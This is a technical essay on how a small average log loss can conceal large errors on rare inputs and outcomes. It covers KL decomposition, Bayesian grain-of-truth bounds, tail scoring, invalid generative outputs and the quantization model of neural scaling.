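# Small Average Loss and Errors on Rare Facts, Events and Situations

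## What it means for a model to fit the world on average

People who build learning systems, from regressions on a few hundred measurements to language models trained on much of the internet, mostly judge them by their average error over many cases. This average can be low whether the errors are spread thinly across all cases or fall almost entirely on rare facts, events and situations.

An invented harbour shows the second pattern. Each morning a program estimates the chance that the ferry will not sail. On ordinary mornings that chance is 10%, but about one morning in a thousand an easterly gale blows straight into the harbour mouth and raises it to 90%. The program has no wind reading, so it gives about 10% every day. Over several years hardly anyone could tell it from a perfect forecaster, but on a gale morning its estimate is only about a ninth of the true chance.

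### Average and pointwise closeness

The *model class* is the set of all predictors that a learning system could end up with. For a neural network of fixed design, it contains one function for every setting of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For the harbour program, it contains every percentage that the program could apply to all mornings. A learning problem is *realizable* when the process that generates the data belongs to the class. Otherwise, the class is *misspecified*. The harbour class is misspecified because the true process has two percentages and each member of the class has only one. "Approximately realizable" means that some member comes close to the true process by a stated measure, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

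The usual score for a system that gives probabilities is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the program puts cancellation at 10% and the ferry stays in port, the loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3 nats; if the ferry sails, it is −ln 0.9, about 0.1. Even a perfect forecaster has some loss, because the outcome is partly chance. Its average loss is the entropy of the outcome, and no predictor can go lower. *Excess loss* is whatever a model loses on top of that. For an input x with true probabilities p(y|x) and model probabilities q(y|x), the excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from truth to model:

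KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y|x) ln [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ], summed over the possible outcomes y.

For a given input, the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest possible expected loss is zero only when the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones. Averaging this gap over inputs, each weighted by how often it comes up, gives the model's excess loss.

The harbour example has two inputs, ordinary mornings and gale mornings, which are enough to show that two notions of closeness can differ. All figures are in nats.

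| Single figure for every morning | Excess, ordinary morning | Excess, gale morning | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.08% (lowest average) | 0.000004 | 1.75 | 0.0018 |
| 50% (lowest worst case) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The lowest possible average loss here is 0.325 nats, and the program in the first row, which training on average loss picks, comes within about half a percent of it. The class therefore nearly contains the truth when closeness is averaged over inputs. *Pointwise error* is the error at each input separately, so the worst input counts, and every program in the class has an error of at least 0.37 on some input.

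The gale is a *rare input*, a situation that seldom comes up. A *rare outcome* is a result that is unlikely in a given situation, even a common one, such as a collision on a calm day. Checking every input separately does not help much with rare outcomes. If the true chance of a collision is one in ten thousand and a model gives one in a million, the KL divergence on each calm morning is only about 0.0004 nats. *Tail misfit* is systematic error on rare inputs or rare outcomes, whatever its cause.

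### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a model's excess over the lowest possible loss into three parts, which have different causes and remedies. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) organise their review of the theory, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, around the same split. Approximation error is the gap between the lowest possible loss and the loss of the best model in the class. Estimation error arises because the model that best fits a finite sample differs somewhat from the one that is really best. Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the model that best fits the sample.

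Approximation, estimation and optimization error can each produce the same wrong answer on the gale morning, so a passenger who sees "10%" on the board cannot tell which one caused it. The program may have no wind reading (approximation). It may have a wind reading but be trained on a one-year log, which contains no gale about 69% of the time (estimation). Or the log may contain gales, but training may stop before those few mornings have moved the weights much (optimization). Only approximation error is misspecification in the strict sense.

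Approximation error is by definition a gap in average loss, so for the harbour it is only 0.0018 nats. Theorists still have good reason to like the realizable case, because it gives a tighter bound on estimation error. For a family with d parameters and n training examples, Bottou and Bousquet give a general bound that shrinks like √(d/n). When the chosen predictor has zero loss on every training example, which is what they mean by realizable, the bound shrinks like (d/n) ln(n/d). With ten thousand examples per parameter, that is roughly ten times tighter, ignoring constants. Bottou and Bousquet also remark that the best possible predictor is unlikely to belong to the chosen family.

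### Reasoners smaller than their world

Adding a wind gauge would fix the problem with the harbour class. Whether some class is always big enough is a harder question, and it matters most when the reasoner is part of what it has to predict.

Bayesian learning theory makes the question exact. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of weights over hypotheses, and shifts weight towards those that predicted well. The prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true environment some positive weight, however small. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) brought the idea into game theory. It showed that if each player in an endlessly repeated game gives some positive probability to the strategy the opponent really follows, both will in time predict the play accurately.

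If a learner's prior gives the true environment weight w, the learner's probability for any history is at least w times the true probability. Taking logarithms shows that its total log loss exceeds that of a perfect forecaster by at most ln(1/w), however long the history is. For a weight of one in a million, the excess is at most 13.8 nats, or about 0.000014 nats per prediction over a million predictions. But the bound allows all 13.8 nats to fall on one rare event.

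The Blackwell–Dubins theorem of 1962 starts from a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires that any event to which the learner gives probability zero really has probability zero. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* contains a full proof. Under that condition, with true probability one, the learner's forecasts of the entire remaining future converge to the true ones in total variation, which is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any event. This is a strong result, but it has limits that matter for rare things. It gives no rate of convergence. It concerns absolute gaps, and a gap of 0.001 is small for a coin toss but enormous for an event whose true chance is 0.0001. It also covers only the history that the learner actually experiences. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that an agent with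 a grain of truth may still never learn to act well where one wrong move does permanent damage, because it avoids the moves that would correct its prior.

The condition is not necessary either. In QuantEcon's worked example, two learners watch tosses of a coin that lands heads exactly 65% of the time. One starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. Each spreads its prior smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, and the theorem does not apply. Both estimates still converge on 65%, and the distance between the two learners' forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23 within 600 tosses. Here it was enough that both priors gave some probability to every interval around 65%, however small.

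It is hard for a reasoner inside the world it models to have an exact grain of truth. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite automaton running inside a larger computation. The environment then has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is, and they argue that such an agent should never stop learning. More computing power does not remove the difficulty. AIXI is an idealised Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI itself in this way, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, a world that contains a second AIXI lies outside the first one's hypotheses.

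Leike and colleagues give a small example of the same trouble. Two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until betrayed, and defect from then on. The best reply to such beliefs is a strategy of the same kind, so the grain of truth holds. If "copy the opponent's last move" is added to the strategies each player considers possible, the best reply is no longer among them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in theory in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by constructing a class that contains all computable strategies and the best replies to them. The construction relies on a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and that may answer at random where a definite answer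 would contradict itself. A real machine can approximate these strategies as closely as one likes, but it can never determine how close it has come.

In the worst case, an agent can do very badly if the true world is not among those it considers. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that considers only worlds in which each observation depends on the latest action and chance. The agent takes a bad action for as long as the observations strictly alternate, and the good action forever after the first break in the pattern. In every world it considers, a long alternation is so unlikely that this policy has almost no regret, meaning that it does almost as well as the best available policy. In a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever. Adding alternation to the class of worlds only moves the problem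 to some other regular sequence. The author concedes that the example is contrived and that real training might never select such a policy. The example still refutes any general guarantee that good behaviour inside a class carries over to worlds outside it.

### The case that large networks come close enough

However, a model does not have to describe every molecule to make useful forecasts about a ferry. Any model that predicts the real world is almost certainly misspecified, and the case for large networks rests on the claim that the gap between model and world has become small enough to ignore.

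Universal approximation theorems establish that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. Jiao and colleagues call these results qualitative because they do not specify how many units are enough. Quantitative versions show how many parameters pointwise accuracy can require. For functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives, the largest error at any point shrinks roughly like N^(−s/d), where N is the number of parameters. With one derivative and ten variables, halving that error takes about a thousand times as many parameters. In an older result for a more restricted family of functions, the exponent for average squared error does not depend on d.

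Neural networks with more parameters than training examples can often fit their training data exactly, in some experiments even after the experimenters had shuffled the labels at random. Classical theory would predict a large estimation error for such a flexible class of functions. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) observes that the classical trade-off suggests learning should be impossible for some practical architectures, but does not prove it. Jiao and colleagues review newer bounds that limit the size of the weights instead of their number, and these can stay meaningful when parameters outnumber examples. So a class can be large enough to come close to containing the truth and still be learnable. However, an exact fit to the training examples does not show that a network has learned about events missing from them, such as a gale that was never recorded in the log.

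Loss on fresh text falls smoothly as networks and datasets grow, close to a power law, and this observation persuades most practitioners. One would expect this shape if networks learned skills in order of how often they are useful. Even Lewandowski and colleagues, who study the limits on any agent, call growth in capacity a major source of progress in machine learning.

Separately built models also reach similar average losses. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured the log loss per character of four models, of roughly one to eight billion parameters, on the same web text. Beyond a thousand characters of context, three of the four agreed almost perfectly. At long context, the uncertainty in the model's forecasts also matched its average loss for three of the four. This would happen if the models were very good approximations to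 the true distribution of text, though Scheibner, Smith and Bialek caution that other explanations are possible. For example, the harbour program is wrong about the gale even though, at 10.08%, the uncertainty in its forecast exactly equals its average loss of 0.3268 nats.

### The unknown floor

In the harbour example, we can find the excess loss by subtracting 0.325 from 0.327 because we made up the true process. We can't do this for natural text, because an ideal predictor's loss would equal the entropy of the next word or character given what came before, and that entropy is unknown. A real model's loss is only an upper bound on it. Scheibner and colleagues found that the loss on web text was still falling slowly at about ten thousand characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. Their data do not rule out an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls towards zero as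 the context grows. Researchers sometimes use the measured loss as an estimate of the entropy, as *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) does. That is reasonable for studying how entropy changes with context, but it assumes the excess is zero.

Two models can still be compared on the same text, because the floor is the same for both. If one model's loss is 0.01 nats lower, its excess loss is also 0.01 nats lower. The comparison does not show how much excess loss the better model still has, and neither do single predictions. Scheibner and colleagues found a growing share of near-certain predictions at long context and a nearly exponential tail of predictions with very high loss. A high loss on one prediction may reflect real unpredictability in the text or something the model has failed to learn.

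Text also contains far more rare inputs than the harbour does. In a *power law*, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another. The best-known example is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, which states that the r-th most common word in a large body of text appears with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r. If a million distinct items followed this law exactly, the 1,000 most common would make up 52% of all occurrences. The 900,000 items below rank 100,000 would each appear less than once in 1.4 million draws, but together they would make up 16% of occurrences, whereas gales come on only one morning in a thousand. These items form a *long tail*, a large group of items that are each rare but jointly hold a sizeable share. Learning any single item in the tail improves the average by almost nothing.

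## How an average loss can hide large errors on rare cases

Because excess loss is an average of KL divergences, it is a weighted sum, and the weights are the frequencies with which inputs come up. If f(x) is the share of all cases in which input x occurs, and KL(x) is the divergence there, then

average excess loss = Σ f(x) · KL(x), summed over all inputs x.

The formula holds because KL(x) is the model's expected log loss at x, Σ p(y|x) ln[1/q(y|x)], minus that of a perfect forecaster, Σ p(y|x) ln[1/p(y|x)]. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same frequency-weighted average to define how far a model is from the true distribution.

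In the harbour example, gale mornings contribute 0.001 × 1.75 = 0.00175 nats to the average excess loss and ordinary mornings about 0.000004, so one morning in a thousand accounts for 99.8% of the excess. A second program that forecasts gale mornings perfectly but gives 11.9% instead of 10% on ordinary mornings would also have an average excess loss of about 0.0018 nats. A harbour master who saw only the two averages could not tell which program would fail in a gale.

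A language model's input is all the text before the next word, and hardly any long text occurs twice. It is therefore more useful to group inputs, for example all passages whose next word depends on the birthplace of one minor poet, and to let f be the frequency of the group. The loss on a whole text also splits into a sum. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the chain rule to write the KL divergence for a whole sequence as the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

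### How many bad errors a small average allows

If a share s of all cases has an error of at least t nats, those cases contribute at least s × t to the average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So s can be at most the average divided by t, which is Markov's inequality. With an average excess loss of 0.01 nats, errors of 5 nats or more can affect at most 0.01/5 = 0.2% of cases, or 2 million in a billion predictions.

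When only one answer is correct, an error of 5 nats means the model gives that answer a probability of e⁻⁵, about 0.67%. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes of error, all with an average excess of 0.01 nats.

| Error of at least | Probability given to the only correct answer | Largest possible share of cases | Largest number in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 nats | 50% or less | 1.4% | 14.4 million |
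| 2.3 nats | 10% or less | 0.43% | 4.3 million |
| 5 nats | 0.67% or less | 0.2% | 2 million |
| 10 nats | 0.0045% or less | 0.1% | 1 million |

These figures are upper bounds. A model reaches the 2 million only if its error is exactly 5 nats on those cases and zero on the other 998 million. Another model with the same average could have no error above 0.01 nats. For natural text, even the upper bound is hypothetical, because nobody knows the excess loss.

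The ceiling also holds only for the mix of cases that produced the average. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that failures which look negligible in training can become much more common when the way people use a model changes, whether by accident or because of an attacker. If the bad cases, 0.2% of the original mix, become ten times as common in use, they make up 2% of cases.

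### Rare outcomes in common situations

Markov's inequality counts cases in which the forecast as a whole is far off, so it can miss a badly wrong probability for a rare outcome even if the same error occurs every day. Suppose that the true chance of a collision on each calm crossing is p = one in a million and the model gives q = one in a billion. Over a billion crossings there will be about a thousand collisions, and the model's figure implies one. The excess log loss per crossing is

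p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≈ 0.0000069 − 0.0000010 = 0.0000059 nats.

The first term is the extra loss from a collision, 6.9 nats, times the one-in-a-million chance of a collision. The second is a tiny reduction in loss on every safe crossing, because the model gave that outcome slightly too much probability. The squared error, (p − q)², is about 10⁻¹².

A forecaster who gave a fair coin a 50.17% chance of heads would incur the same excess log loss, 5.9 millionths of a nat. A squared error of 10⁻¹² corresponds to giving heads a 50.0001% chance. Log loss is therefore much more sensitive to the collision error than squared error is, but an average over varied cases would hide the error under either measure.

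The difference comes from how each measure weights errors on probabilities near zero. Parulekar and Liu use a general formula in which the penalty for forecasting q when the truth is p is the integral of (t − p) ω(t) from p to q, where ω is a weight function. Squared error has a constant weight. Log loss has weight 1/[t(1 − t)], which is close to 1/t for small t. The Itakura–Saito loss, used in earlier work on rare-event estimates, has weight 1/t². If a model understates the chance by a fixed factor, then as p approaches zero the squared-error penalty shrinks in proportion to p², the log-loss penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to p, and the Itakura–Saito penalty stays the same.

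| Measure | Truth 1 in 1,000, forecast 1 in a million | Truth 1 in a million, forecast 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Excess log loss | 0.0059 | 0.0000059 |
| Itakura–Saito | 992 | 992 |

When an event that a forecaster called nearly impossible happens, the log loss for that day is large. On average, though, log loss penalises overstating a small probability more than understating it by the same factor. If the model gave the collision one chance in a thousand, when the true chance is one in a million, the excess average loss would be 0.00099 nats, about 170 times as much as for a thousandfold understatement. Parulekar and Liu find that with a weight of t^(−α), understatement is penalised more heavily only when α is above 1.5, and log loss has an α of 1 near zero.

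If an event can happen, a forecast of exactly zero makes the expected loss infinite, because the loss when the event occurs is −ln 0. But the expected loss rises very slowly as the forecast approaches zero. With the true chance still one in a million, a forecast of one in 10¹⁰⁰ adds only about 0.0002 nats per crossing. The infinite loss also shows up in a sample average only if the event occurs in the sample. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, point out that a model's true log loss can be unbounded while its average on a sample looks close to ideal. They mix the trained model with a small share of the uniform distribution so that nothing gets probability zero. This makes the loss finite, but the small probabilities it supplies are unrelated to the true ones.

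A good average score can also hide errors about extreme values in forecasts of quantities, such as the size of an insurance claim. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. Log loss and squared error are both proper. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. They start from the true distribution and mix in a small share λ of one with a heavier tail. As λ shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible, but however small λ is, the heavier tail still dominates the mixture at extreme enough values.

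Understating a tail can add just as little to the average loss. Suppose the chance of a claim larger than s is proportional to 1/s². A forecast is exactly right up to the size that one claim in a million exceeds, and beyond that it follows the best-fitting exponential curve. Its average excess log loss is about 0.0000002 nats, but it understates the chance of a claim more than twenty times that size by a factor of about 450,000.

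*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) concludes that proper scoring rules do not help in judging tail behaviour. Brehmer and Strokorb reach a little milder conclusion. Their theorem concerns the shape of the tail in the limit, and they note that practical questions often concern a high quantile, or the average loss beyond that quantile, which scores can assess better than the limiting shape.

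### Learners with a bounded total error

A Bayesian learner whose prior gives the truth a positive weight w (a "grain of truth") has a much stronger guarantee than a small average loss. Its total excess loss is at most ln(1/w), and so is the expected sum of its KL divergences along the whole sequence it observes. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives this for any countable set of hypotheses that contains the truth, without requiring the observations to be independent.

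A learner might give a weight of w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to a process whose shortest description as a computer program takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The total excess is then at most 1,000 × ln 2 = 693 nats. Dividing by 5, as in Markov's inequality, shows that the expected number of errors of 5 nats or more is below 139 over all time. A model with a constant average excess of 0.01 nats would reach 693 nats after about 69,000 predictions and 10 million nats after a billion.

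The 139 is an expected total, and the total in an unlucky run can be much larger. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives an example with a fair coin and a learner that splits its prior between "always heads" and the truth. If the split is even, the expected total is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But about once in a million runs the coin starts with twenty heads, and by then the learner gives tails a probability of roughly one in two million when the true probability is a half. The total in such a run exceeds 58 nats. Hutter notes that after a fixed number of observations, bounds on the total guarantee nothing about the next one.

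If the prior is spread smoothly over a continuous range, the true value has weight w = 0, so ln(1/w) is infinite. Under regularity conditions, the loss is still small if the true value lies within the range. Hutter's bound for d adjustable parameters grows like (d/2) ln n after n observations. For one parameter, the growing part is about 9 nats after a billion predictions.

The bound fails when the truth lies outside the prior's range. A Bayesian version of the harbour program, with a prior spread over every fixed percentage, would settle close to 10.08%. The thousandth gale would then add the same 1.75 nats of excess loss as the hundredth, and the total excess would reach about 1,750 nats over a million mornings and keep growing.

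Theorists usually respond by using a different measure, regret. In *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (2021), regret is the learner's loss minus that of the best member of the hypothesis class. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) also analyses regret when the true process is outside the class. The settled harbour program has almost no regret, because the best member of its class is just as wrong about gales.

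Real networks at best approximate an ideal Bayesian learner, and Li and Teng ask how much of the ideal learner's guarantee still holds for them. In their setting, nature picks one of many environments, each with its own weight w, and generates a sequence from it. The ideal predictor averages over the environments in proportion to their weights. A trained predictor has a slightly higher total log loss, by η over the whole sequence. Li and Teng prove that the trained predictor's extra error in an environment of weight w is at most η/w, up to a constant factor, and that this bound can't be improved in general.

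Their construction puts all the error after one rare opening. One environment always starts with this opening, which has only a one-in-a-million chance across all environments. The altered predictor differs from the ideal one only in the million steps after the opening, where it guesses like a coin toss. Each of those steps adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs in only one in a million sequences, so the total gap η is at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. Yet in that environment the altered predictor guesses blindly a million times in a row. A total gap of one bit is also tiny in practice, since a language model with an average excess loss of 0.01 nats per word exceeds it within 70 words.

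Even when the learner's prior gives the truth some probability, the bound covers only what the learner observes, so a badly wrong forecast for gale mornings adds nothing to the loss before the first gale. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a learner that chooses among safe and risky options for T rounds. The learner's prior gives each risky option only a 1/T² chance of being good. The KL divergence from the truth to this prior is small, growing only with the logarithm of T. But the probability that the learner ever tries a risky option is of order 1/T, and it loses a constant amount in every round by sticking to the safe ones.

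### Outputs that should never occur

A system that generates text, code or images can also fail by producing outputs that the true process never produces, such as a program that does not compile. Researchers call these outputs *invalid*. Whether a low log loss prevents them depends largely on whether the model class contains the true process.

Suppose that all the real data are valid, and that the model produces an invalid output with probability m. At best, it gives each real output 1 − m times its true probability, so its excess loss is at least ln[1/(1 − m)], which is at least m. If the excess loss per output is ε, the share of invalid outputs is therefore at most ε. For example, if the excess is 0.01 nats, at most 1% of outputs are invalid.

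The excess in the formula is for a complete output. If a model has an excess of 0.01 nats per word and writes texts of 1,000 words, its excess is 10 nats per text by the chain rule, and the formula allows more than 99.99% of the texts to be invalid. A real model could do much better, but the loss alone would not be enough to tell.

When the class contains the true distribution, training can push the excess loss towards zero, and the share of invalid outputs falls with it. Rittler and Chaudhuri calculate how many examples this takes for a finite class of models. The number grows with the logarithm of the size of the class and in proportion to 1/min(ε₁², ε₂), where ε₁ is the tolerated distance from the truth in total variation and ε₂ is the tolerated share of invalid outputs. The learner picks the model with the lowest log loss on the examples, without checking any outputs for validity. The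 dependence on 1/ε₂ is close to the best possible for a learner that must pick a model from the class. Rittler and Chaudhuri construct cases in which such a learner, given no more than 1/(8ε₂) examples, misses the target at least a quarter of the time. If the tolerated share is one in a million, 1/(8ε₂) is 125,000 examples.

When no model in the class matches the true distribution, the model with the lowest log loss may produce mostly invalid outputs. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* with data spread evenly over an irregular region and a class of models that are each uniform over a rectangle. The best fit by log loss is the smallest rectangle that covers all the data. If the region fills a fifth of that rectangle, 80% of what the model generates is invalid, and its excess loss is ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats no matter how much data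 it is trained on. A smaller rectangle inside the region would produce only valid outputs, but it would give some real examples probability zero, so its log loss would be infinite and training on log loss would never choose it. Hanneke and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each example, which allows a model to give a few real examples probability zero to avoid generating invalid ones.

They also give the learner an oracle, which answers whether a particular output is valid. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if the learner must end up with a model from the original class, but only polynomially if it may use a model outside the class. Rittler and Chaudhuri analyse a simple way to build a model outside the class, which is to train as usual, learn a filter from checked outputs, and remove whatever the filter rejects. When the rule for validity is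 simple enough to learn and the trained model produces valid outputs at a reasonable rate, the number of checks grows roughly like 1/ε₂. They leave open how well log loss can do when the class doesn't contain the true distribution.

### How small an excess is small enough

The large errors in all these examples become impossible once the average excess loss is small enough. Every term in the sum of f(x) · KL(x) is zero or more, so no term can be larger than the total, and the error at an input of frequency f is at most the average excess divided by f. The table shows the average excess that would guarantee an error of at most 0.1 nats on a single input. If that input has only one correct answer, the model must then give it a probability of at least 90%.

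| How often the input comes up | Average excess loss that guarantees the error is at most 0.1 nats |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000001 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000000001 nats |

An average excess loss of 0.01 nats allows an excess of up to 10,000 nats on a one-in-a-million input, which is no limit in practice. Guaranteeing accurate forecasts of rare outcomes is harder still. To guarantee that a forecast for a one-in-a-million collision is within a factor of two of the truth, the excess on calm crossings must be below about 0.0000002 nats. If the collision risk arises only in weather that occurs one day in a thousand, the average excess over all days must be a thousand times smaller than that.

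A more persuasive objection is that these limits describe the worst case, in which the whole excess falls on one input. A network that has learned arithmetic or grammar from common cases will usually apply it to uncommon ones too. Users may also encounter much the same mix of cases as in the training data, and then the average is roughly what they experience. Li and Teng give this view some support. When they average over environments in their training proportions, an approximate predictor's extra error is only of order η, and they suggest this may explain why approximation does less harm in practice than the worst case implies.

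A small average loss is reassuring only if each kind of task stays as common in use as it was in training. The *density ratio* is how many times more common an input is in use than in training. If the density ratio of every environment is at most C, the average error is at most of order log C + Cη, where η is the approximation error. So if a kind of task becomes a thousand times more common, the approximation error can become a thousand times larger. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add training examples, real or synthetic, for tasks that are important but rare in the data.

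Another response is to require accuracy on every input from the start, rather than rely on a small average loss to produce it. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculate how many training examples are needed to guarantee this when the function to be learned may be any neural network of a given design that uses a common type of unit called a ReLU. Under very general assumptions, the number grows exponentially with both the depth of the network and its number of input variables, whatever the training method. The guarantee must cover every function in this class, so some particular functions may be much easier to learn.

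## Why frequent skills are learned before rare ones

A trained network's small average excess loss may or may not be concentrated on rare inputs, depending largely on the order in which training removes errors. If the network improved on every kind of input at the same pace, its errors would be small nearly everywhere once its average excess loss was low, but if it learned common inputs first, it would still make its original errors on rare ones.

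In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a precise version of the idea that models learn common skills before rare ones. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly, as a power law, while particular abilities often appear suddenly in larger models.

### The quantization model

A *quantum* is a discrete piece of knowledge or skill that a network has either learned or not, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. The quantization model rests on three hypotheses:

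- Prediction breaks down into a set of quanta, and a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law.

Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least often needed. The share of predictions that need quantum k is

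pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each prediction needs one quantum, and that its expected loss is b before the network learns that quantum and a afterwards. After the first n quanta, the average loss is

Lₙ = a + (b − a) Σ pₖ, summed over all k > n.

Replacing the sum by an integral gives

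Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / [α ζ(α+1)].

If a is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, the left-hand side is the excess loss, and it falls as n^−α.

All the remaining excess loss comes from quanta that the network has not learned. A prediction that needs one of them still has the full excess loss of b − a, so further training reduces the number of bad predictions without improving the ones that stay bad. Markov's inequality limits how many large errors there can be for a given average excess loss, and the quantization model reaches that limit exactly.

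Michaud and colleagues then assume that every quantum takes up C parameters, so a network with N parameters learns about N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^−α. If a network needs τ examples to learn a quantum, it learns every quantum with Dpₖ ≥ τ from a training set of D examples. The number of quanta learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. In an earlier model by Marcus Hutter, a single occurrence in the data is enough to learn a feature. Requiring many occurrences makes the predicted learning curve less erratic.

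Learning rare skills takes a very large amount of training text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) assumes that the number of examples needed varies by task. A task that comes up once in a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes 1,000 examples to learn would need a trillion tokens of training text. Training on the same text again does not help, because repeated passes create no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out.

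### Sudden steps under a smooth average

To test whether this mechanism can work in a real network, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 random data bits. The control bit that is on picks one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three data bits, and the network must tell whether an odd or even number of them are on. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about 35% of examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

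In networks with a single hidden layer, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent subtask to the least, and the mean loss fell smoothly. Networks also learned more subtasks when they were wider or trained on more data, in roughly the same order, though the order was less regular as width increased.

Michaud and colleagues expected from their theory that the time needed to learn a subtask would be inversely proportional to its frequency, but it grew only as frequency^−0.81, so a subtask a thousand times rarer took about 270 times as long. In the runs on a fixed training set, they measured each network when its mean test loss was lowest, and some networks learned more subtasks after that point. Stopping training at the lowest mean test loss can therefore prevent a network from learning skills that it could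 learn from the same data.

Multitask sparse parity consists of separate skills by design. The experiment shows that learning such skills one by one can produce a power law, but it does not show that language consists of separate skills.

### Token by token in language models

Michaud and colleagues studied language models using Pythia, a suite that EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. They measured the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) on each of about 10 million tokens of held-out text. Across the six smallest models, mean loss fell as N^−0.083, where N is the number of parameters. They left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend.

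Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 nats. This looks like a growing set of solved predictions beside a shrinking set of bad ones, though a high loss on a token may also mean that the text is hard for anyone to predict. Unlike losses on sparse parity, these losses also didn't separate into a solved group and an unsolved group.

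The quantization model also fits individual tokens only partly. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the latter depend on several quanta, and call them "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes. This explanation is hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run at each size.

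Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens whose losses would respond similarly to small changes in the weights. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size falls with rank as a power law with exponent −1.08. The measured exponent was about −1.24, which agrees with the prediction given their estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. But on sparse parity, where the true exponent is −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

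### How slowly the remaining excess shrinks

If the exponent really is 0.083, progress on the long tail is slow. Halving the remaining excess loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta and about 8,500 times as much data. If every quantum needs the same number of parameters, it also takes about 4,200 times as many parameters. A network that had learned the million most common quanta would still have about 30% of the excess loss it started with.

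The figure of 4,200 is sensitive to the exponent, which is uncertain. The Pythia fit uses the total loss, which assumes that a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If half of a model's loss were irreducible, the other half would be falling twice as fast in percentage terms, with a local exponent of 0.166. Estimates that allow for irreducible loss also give larger exponents. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) quote 0.34 from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of scaling, whose formula includes a constant for the loss that scaling cannot remove.

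| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Growth in quanta needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia models, no irreducible loss | 0.083 | 4,200 times |
| Pythia models, half the loss irreducible | 0.166 | 65 times |
| Sizes of the token groups | 0.24 | 18 times |
| Chinchilla fit | 0.34 | 8 times |

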